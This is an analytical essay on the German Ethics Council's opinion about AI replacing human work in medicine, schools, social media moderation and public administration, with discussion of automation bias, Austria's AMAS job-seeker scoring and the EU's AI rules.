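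A more recent experiment reveals a gap in the scale. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, studied almost a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on the language model GPT-4, others used a tutor version that withheld the answers and gave hints their teachers had helped to design, and a control group had only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot improved results during practice by 48 per cent and the tutor version by 127 per cent. In a later exam without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than the control group, while those who had used the tutor version scored about the same as the control group.

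The two chatbots took over a similar share of the teacher's work, so the Council's scale would put them close together, but they differed in how much of the pupil's work they took over. The ordinary chatbot would solve the problem for any pupil who asked, and many did. In medicine it makes sense to measure how much of the professional's activity a machine replaces, because patients mainly want to get well. Pupils, however, have to do the thinking themselves, so a tool can diminish them without replacing any of the teacher's work. The Council does account for this in its test of expansion and diminishment, since its third recommendation on schools favours narrow tools only if they demonstrably expand their users' abilities.

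The scale also misses the problem with classroom surveillance. Some Chinese schools use cameras, microphones and wearable sensors to record pupils' attention, emotions and heart rates. This replaces little of the teaching, yet the Council judges it more harshly than any tutoring system. It considers such monitoring unjustifiable with current technology because the measurements are unreliable and pupils may behave differently when they feel watched. Some members wanted a permanent ban, while others would accept future monitoring if it demonstrably improved learning without unacceptable effects on privacy and autonomy. The EU's AI Act settled part of this dispute in February 2025, when its ban on systems that infer emotions in schools took effect, with exceptions for medical or safety reasons.

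### Why pupils need a personal counterpart

The Council objects to a robot teacher because it believes education should form people who are free, able to judge for themselves and capable of taking responsibility. For this, students have to do more than acquire information. They also have to relate what they learn to their own lives, see through ideologies and develop ideas of their own.

The Council argues that this kind of learning requires communication with a person. A teacher can arouse curiosity and be someone pupils identify with. A teacher can also check whether a pupil has understood something, which the Council thinks digital learning alone cannot do. It adds that the pandemic showed how much pupils need to be with other people at school.

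These are good reasons for keeping teachers, but the Council states its conclusion in a weaker and a stronger form. It first says it is "questionable" whether education can succeed without a personal counterpart, then says the communicative side of learning, which requires such a counterpart, is indispensable. The stronger claim cannot apply to every act of learning, because many adults have taught themselves a subject from books. It is more plausible for a child's schooling as a whole.

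On that reading, software could run many individual lessons as long as pupils also had teachers who knew them. The Council seems to accept this, since it recommends that AI tools also be available for studying alone (recommendation 7 on schools). It doesn't say how many hours with a teacher are enough.

### How the rules tighten

The recommendations set stricter duties as AI replaces more human activity. In medicine, patients need more information and support as AI takes over more of their treatment. The eighth recommendation on medicine also calls for active efforts to counter patients' feeling of being treated as objects. In schools, AI tools need stricter evaluation the more human activity they replace. Each field could use the other's rule, because a pupil with an AI tutor also deserves an explanation and a therapy app needs strict evaluation.

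The Council rejects complete replacement in both medicine and schools, even where staff are short. In its ninth recommendation on medicine, it says that complete replacement would endanger patients' well-being, and in its tenth on schools, that it would contradict the Council's idea of education. In the chapter on schools, the Council explains that technology must not take the pressure off governments to hire and pay for enough teachers, but that schools should not forgo useful tools just because they only relieve symptoms. This position is sensible for a ministry planning its budget, but it offers little to a person with depression who has no therapist this year.

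The Council also wants training to counter deskilling in both professions. The best-known evidence on doctors comes from colonoscopy, in which they look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres, doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of examinations before the centres introduced AI. After they had begun to use AI routinely, they found adenomas in 22.4 per cent of the examinations done without it. Sánchez treats the drop as a signal that needs further testing, because a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as a change in the patients.

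AI also helps doctors while it is running. Sánchez reports a randomised trial of 685 patients in which it raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. A hospital that always has the software may find more adenomas even if its doctors' own skills decline. The decline would show when the software failed or missed something, which is when the Council relies on the doctor. Training may not prevent this, since in another trial in the review, erroneous AI advice misled doctors who had been trained in using AI.

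### When the better treatment has no doctor in it

The fifth recommendation on medicine, for access to AI that careful studies have proved superior, can conflict with the ninth, against completely replacing doctors. They are compatible as long as AI works best with a doctor, but a system might work better alone.

Sánchez describes an experiment that illustrates this possibility. Doctors diagnosed written cases with or without the help of GPT-4. Those with access to it scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 92 per cent, which shows that adding a human can make the result worse. The experiment does not prove that patients would do better without a doctor, because somebody had already collected the relevant facts for each case.

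The Council could answer that the two recommendations are about different things. A patient can have access to a superior diagnostic program and still have a doctor who explains the options, plans the treatment and takes responsibility for it. Existing systems already allow this division of work. Sánchez cites a trial with 900 diabetes patients in which software replaced the specialist in one step, detecting diabetic eye disease without a specialist checking the images, while the patients kept their doctors. The software correctly identified 87.2 per cent of those with the disease and 90.7 per cent of those without it.

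This answer resolves much of the conflict, but it clashes with another of the Council's demands. In the text of the chapter, the Council says that doctors have a duty to critically check the results of their technical instruments and cannot delegate it. If a program is better than the doctor, overruling it may harm the patient, but checking its results without ever overruling it is only a formality.

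PRAIM gives an idea of the benefits and harms such checking can bring. In the group with AI, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose images the software had tagged as normal, and 20 of them had cancer. That is about 95 recalls per cancer, compared with about seven in the group as a whole. The human check may have been vital for those 20 women. The others had unnecessary further tests and probably some anxious days. Deciding whether to keep the check requires weighing these outcomes, and appealing to the doctor's duty is not enough.

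A demand for transparency causes a similar problem. The Council says doctors must not use AI to propose decisions with serious consequences for survival or quality of life unless its basic workings can be explained. An opaque program that saved more lives would therefore be both required and forbidden. The Council itself points out that doctors responsibly use many devices and treatments they do not fully understand.

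The ninth recommendation is most convincing for complex treatment. A cancer patient may have to choose between a longer life and fewer side effects, and a diagnostic score cannot settle that choice. The patient has good reason to want a person who listens and takes responsibility for the plan. For a single scan or blood test, the fifth recommendation should take priority, even if that means no doctor checks the result. The Council does not make this distinction, but its reasoning supports it, since it rejects complete replacement for the sake of the patient's well-being. If careful trials showed that patients did better with software alone, including in how well informed and cared for they felt, their well-being would no longer be a reason against complete replacement.

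## Public communication and public administration: replacement without a named degree

In its chapters on public communication and public administration, the Council names no degree of replacement and instead asks whose options grow and whose shrink. The answers depend mostly on the goals platforms set for their software and on whether officials really examine the advice they get from their own software.

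### Choosing what people see

The German Ethics Council calls social media a prime example of very comprehensive delegation to algorithms, and they come closer to complete replacement than almost anything else in its opinion. A newspaper has a limited staff who select and check what it prints. On a social media platform, users produce much of the material, and software decides which posts each person sees and in what order. According to the Council, algorithms have almost completely replaced human editorial work in selecting posts.

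Yet the Council asks for binding rules rather than human curators. The rules would set out what platforms must disclose about how they select content, with outside checks instead of voluntary promises. Independent researchers should have access to platform data, and companies should not be able to refuse simply by citing trade secrets. Users should be able to switch off personalised selection, choose other criteria or ask to see opinions contrary to their own.

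The Council does not say why it accepts a degree of replacement in public communication that it rejects in hospitals and schools, but the chapter suggests several reasons. Human editors could not cope with the volume of posts. Personalised selection helps people find what interests them, and little-known speakers can reach a large audience. Patients and pupils also need a relationship with a person, while few people would miss having a human editor sort their friends' posts.

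The main reason is that the harm comes from the software's goal. Most platforms make their money from advertising, so they design their feeds to hold people's attention for as long as possible. In 2018 Facebook began to give more reach to posts that drew many shares, reactions and comments, and posts that made people angry did best. According to internal documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen gave to the Wall Street Journal, political parties in several countries noticed this and adapted. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 per cent negative.

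Software had already ranked posts before 2018, so the degree of replacement stayed the same while parties that wanted to argue calmly lost much of their audience. A scale of degrees cannot measure such a change. The Council's proposal for a publicly funded European platform fits this reading, because the platform would presumably also sort posts by algorithm, but without the commercial aim of keeping people online.

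It is debatable whether a personalised feed replaces anything, because no editor ever compiled a separate front page for each reader. Part of what the software does is new, which is another reason to ask how the feed affects people instead of measuring how much human work it took over.

The Council admits that the evidence for some of these effects is limited. Researchers disagree about how common filter bubbles are, and a study of Google results before Germany's 2017 election found hardly any personalisation. The demand for research access follows from this uncertainty. By the Council's own account, user choice is a weaker remedy, because people find it hard to resist a feed designed to hold their attention. The EU's Digital Services Act now requires the largest platforms to open data to vetted researchers and to offer at least one feed that isn't based on profiling, though that feed will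 do little for public debate if few people choose it.

Democratic debate can manage without human curators, but the lack of a personal counterpart matters when software replaces the speakers, because people need to know whether a speaker is human. The Council warns that automated fake accounts substitute for human participants, so that nobody can attribute their messages to a person. It cites an analysis of more than 240 million tweets about the 2020 US election, in which a few thousand bots caused as many spikes in activity as real people did, mostly by reposting.

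### Removing harmful posts

Content moderation means deciding which posts to delete, block or show to fewer people. A user complaint or an automatic keyword search usually starts the process, and people and software then share the checking. Human moderators often work for outside contractors under precarious conditions. They look at killings, child abuse and suicides, and may have only seconds to decide whether a post is satire or whether its author is quoting an insult to criticise it.

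Software can remove brutal images before anyone has to look at them, which clearly benefits moderators. But the Council says it often misjudges context. The Council was writing about the systems of 2022 and earlier, and current language models handle irony and quotation much better. One of the Council's examples reflects a bad rule rather than a failure of software. Facebook's rules protected "white men" from hate speech but not "black children", because they covered race and sex but not age. The news organisation ProPublica, which revealed this in 2017, found the example in material for training human moderators, and people who apply a bad rule consistently will make the same mistake as software.

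The Council considers overblocking, the removal of posts that break no rule, plausible where the law punishes platforms for leaving illegal posts up but not for deleting legal ones. Germany's Network Enforcement Act, which gave platforms 24 hours to remove obviously illegal content after a complaint, drew this criticism. Such a law would give human moderators the same incentive to delete, but software makes it easier to do so on a large scale.

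In 2025 TikTok planned to cut about 150 jobs in its Berlin "trust and safety" department, which moderates content, and 15 in its live-streaming division, according to Eurofound (2025), an EU agency that tracks large job cuts. The Guardian's *TikTok to replace trust and safety team in Germany with AI* (2025) reported that TikTok wanted to dismantle the entire Berlin moderation team and give its work to AI and contract workers. The moderators protested and went on strike. They warned that the plan could put users at risk, as Malay Mail's *Can AI spot hate?* (2025) reported. By August, about 160 of the 400 Berlin employees had lost their jobs, and many had cases before the labour court, according to Zimmermann and Davies's *Berlin's Striking TikTok Workers Stand Up to a Tech Giant* (2025). TikTok had also replaced 280 moderators in the Netherlands with an automated system, according to TechCentral.ie's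 *TikTok replaces 150 German employees with AI* (2025).

These figures count jobs and don't show how much judgement TikTok handed to machines. Contractors may have taken over many of the difficult cases. If so, the distressing material moved from employees to people with less job security, and this isn't the kind of relief the Council had in mind.

The effect on users is just as unclear. The OECD's *TikTok Lays Off Moderators, Increases Reliance on AI for Content Moderation* (2025), an entry in an AI incident database that also covers planned cuts in Britain, lists no reported harm, but wrongly deleted posts rarely make the news. Outsiders would need error rates for each language from before and after the change to judge it. It would help if platforms followed the Council's second recommendation on communication and let outside inspectors see what part algorithms and human moderators play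 in moderation decisions.

The Digital Services Act lets platforms use software to remove posts, but they may not decide users' complaints about removals solely by automated means. This requires human judgement when somebody disputes a removal, which seems a better use of scarce moderators than having them look at everything.

### How advice becomes a decision

In public administration, the Council in principle welcomes software that supports decisions, provided that the responsible official makes the final decision and the authority isn't merely trying to save on staff or speed up its procedures. It worries that the official's role will become a formality.

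1. An authority introduces a risk score and limits it to advice. A named official remains responsible.
2. The official cannot examine the statistical patterns behind the score and has to take it as given.
3. The system proves itself in most cases. Officials get used to it, and its suggestion becomes the normal outcome.
4. Anyone who wants to depart from the suggestion has to do research and justify the departure, perhaps to a superior or a court. Following it takes no extra effort and feels safer.
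5. Officials start to see people in the system's categories, so they have fewer doubts in the first place.
6. Eventually they follow the suggestion even when their own assessment differs.

Moosmüller reports that Armin Grunwald, the Council member who wanted people to keep the final word, named this creeping loss as a particular concern. But in a statement that Euro Security published, Grunwald said that even completely delegating decisions to AI can serve human autonomy, as long as it doesn't lead to discrimination and the human side of the individual case isn't lost.

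Officials may often agree with the software because it is right, so frequent agreement doesn't prove automation bias. The Council cites studies in which statistical methods predicted danger to children more accurately than experienced professionals did. It also notes that officials fell into rigid routines long before they had computers, and that a good system can alert them to an unusual case. An authority therefore needs to know whether its staff catch the system's mistakes, which it can't learn just by counting how often they disagree with it.

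Field evidence on this is mixed. Until 2019, Poland used a computer system to sort unemployed people into three groups. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil rights group, reported that officials changed the classification in fewer than one in a hundred cases. The evidence is more encouraging from a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even when overriding a score required a supervisor's approval. Staff also had their own information about each call, which probably helped them notice the errors.

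### Austria's job-market scores

The Council's most detailed example is the Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem (AMAS), which Austria's public employment service developed to estimate job seekers' chances of finding work within a set period. The system sorted them into groups with high, medium and low chances, which affected the advice, training and support they were offered. Austria's data protection authority prohibited AMAS in August 2020, before its planned nationwide launch, although the opinion describes it as if it were in use. A court lifted the ban that December, but further litigation followed.

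AMAS could expand what a case officer was able to do, because it drew on far more employment histories than any one person can remember and could correct a hasty first impression. Officers could also move a job seeker to another group, but they had to record the change and give reasons for it, while accepting the computer's group required no explanation. This gave busy officers a strong reason to agree with the computer. The system also directed their attention to three categories, although their professional skill lies in finding out what a particular person needs.

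Some job seekers could have gained too. A person in the middle group might have received a training course that would otherwise have gone to somebody who didn't need it, and the score might have protected some people from a prejudiced officer. But the score could also introduce prejudice. The published model deducted points for being a woman, and deducted more points from women, but not men, who cared for relatives or children.

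People in the low group stood to lose the most. Denying them training because of their poor prospects could make the prediction come true. AMAS estimated how likely people were to find work, not how much a course would help them. Someone with poor chances might benefit more from training than someone who would soon find a job anyway. The German Ethics Council cites researchers at the Austrian Academy of Sciences who concluded that the system served a restrictive budget policy. In the Council's view, this directly contradicts the purpose of welfare services, which is to establish what help each person needs, preferably together with that person.

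AMAS took over only the sorting of job seekers, so it would probably count as narrow replacement on the Council's scale for medicine and schools. The Council still criticizes AMAS more harshly than most tutoring systems that do far more of a teacher's work, because that sorting could determine who got help.

### Predictive policing

Police forces use software to predict where crimes will happen or who might commit them. German forces mostly use it to predict places. Several of their programs rely on the observation that one burglary often leads to others nearby soon after. Since 2017 the Federal Criminal Police Office has also used a tool called RADAR-iTE to rate the danger that individual Islamist extremists pose.

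The Council neither condemns nor approves such software across the board. Better predictions may protect victims, but a false alarm can expose an innocent person to police action, and a mistake in software can affect many more people than one officer's misjudgement. The Council also argues from authorship that people obey the law partly because they understand why it is right, and that they would no longer see themselves as responsible for upholding it if surveillance made every offence impossible. This is a good argument against total surveillance, but it hardly applies to an extra patrol in a street with many burglaries.

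Legislators and courts have set some firmer limits. In February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a Hessian provision on automated police data analysis because it set no adequate threshold for using the software. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has prohibited using profiling or personality traits alone to predict that a person will commit a crime.

### Making officials explain why they agree

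In its first recommendation on administration, the Council says that the more a decision affects somebody's legal position, the more attention the individual case should get. In schools, the duties instead grow with the degree of replacement. The rule for administration works better for a system like AMAS, because a small technical step can have serious consequences.

The second recommendation calls for technical and organisational safeguards against automation bias. One possible safeguard is to require users to justify following the software, the opposite of the rule in AMAS. The Council only asks for this idea to be examined, and it had little evidence to draw on. It notes that US authorities attach a warning to scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, but that nobody had yet established whether the warning works.

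A 2000 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick offers some support. Students performed a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed, and those who had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. A duty to justify agreement might have a similar effect, but students in a simulator are weak evidence for how officials would behave with many people waiting to be seen. Officials could also paste the same justification into every file.

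A one-sided duty may also lead tired officials to reject good advice if agreeing takes more work than disagreeing. It would be fairer to have them record their own assessment before they see the score, and then explain any difference. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, designs that made people think before accepting an AI suggestion, for instance by deciding first, reduced overreliance more than explaining the suggestion did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so an authority would probably have to make such a step compulsory.

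The Council also recommends binding quality standards, training in the limits of the software, and effective rights for citizens to inspect and contest decisions. In social services, it says, the software must not displace the conversation in which an official and a client work out together what help is needed.

### What the law now requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect them. In its opinion, the Council asked whether the problem begins earlier, when software only supports a decision. The EU Court of Justice partly answered this question nearly nine months later, in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and the banks made the decisions. The court held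 that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when granting or refusing a loan.

This brings the law close to the Council's account of how advice becomes a decision, since the score's actual influence now matters more than its official label. Later that month, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the same reasoning to AMAS and sent the case back to the lower court. It is hard to prove how strongly officials rely on a score. A job seeker cannot tell from a letter, so authorities would have to record how often staff depart from the software's suggestion and why.

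German administrative law relies more on the formal division of work. The journal article *Germany* (2026) notes that the electronic form of an administrative act does not show how an authority reached the decision, and that German laws define automation in different ways. Under section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, authorities may issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision allows it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Tax and social law have their own rules, which permit full automation when there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case.

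The ban on automated discretion matches the Council's view that weighing people's rights against each other requires human judgement and cannot be reduced to calculation. But complete replacement may do no harm when the task is to work out a benefit from fixed rates. Section 35a leaves a gap because it does not apply if an official approves every suggestion with a click, since the decision is then not formally fully automated.

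Article 14 of the AI Act addresses this situation more directly. It requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems, including many that authorities use to decide on public benefits. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias and disregard or reverse the output. This duty was originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind. Article 14 does not require officials to justify following a suggestion, which is the safeguard the Council wanted examined. An authority could therefore comply even if a well-trained official with the power to overrule the software never did so.
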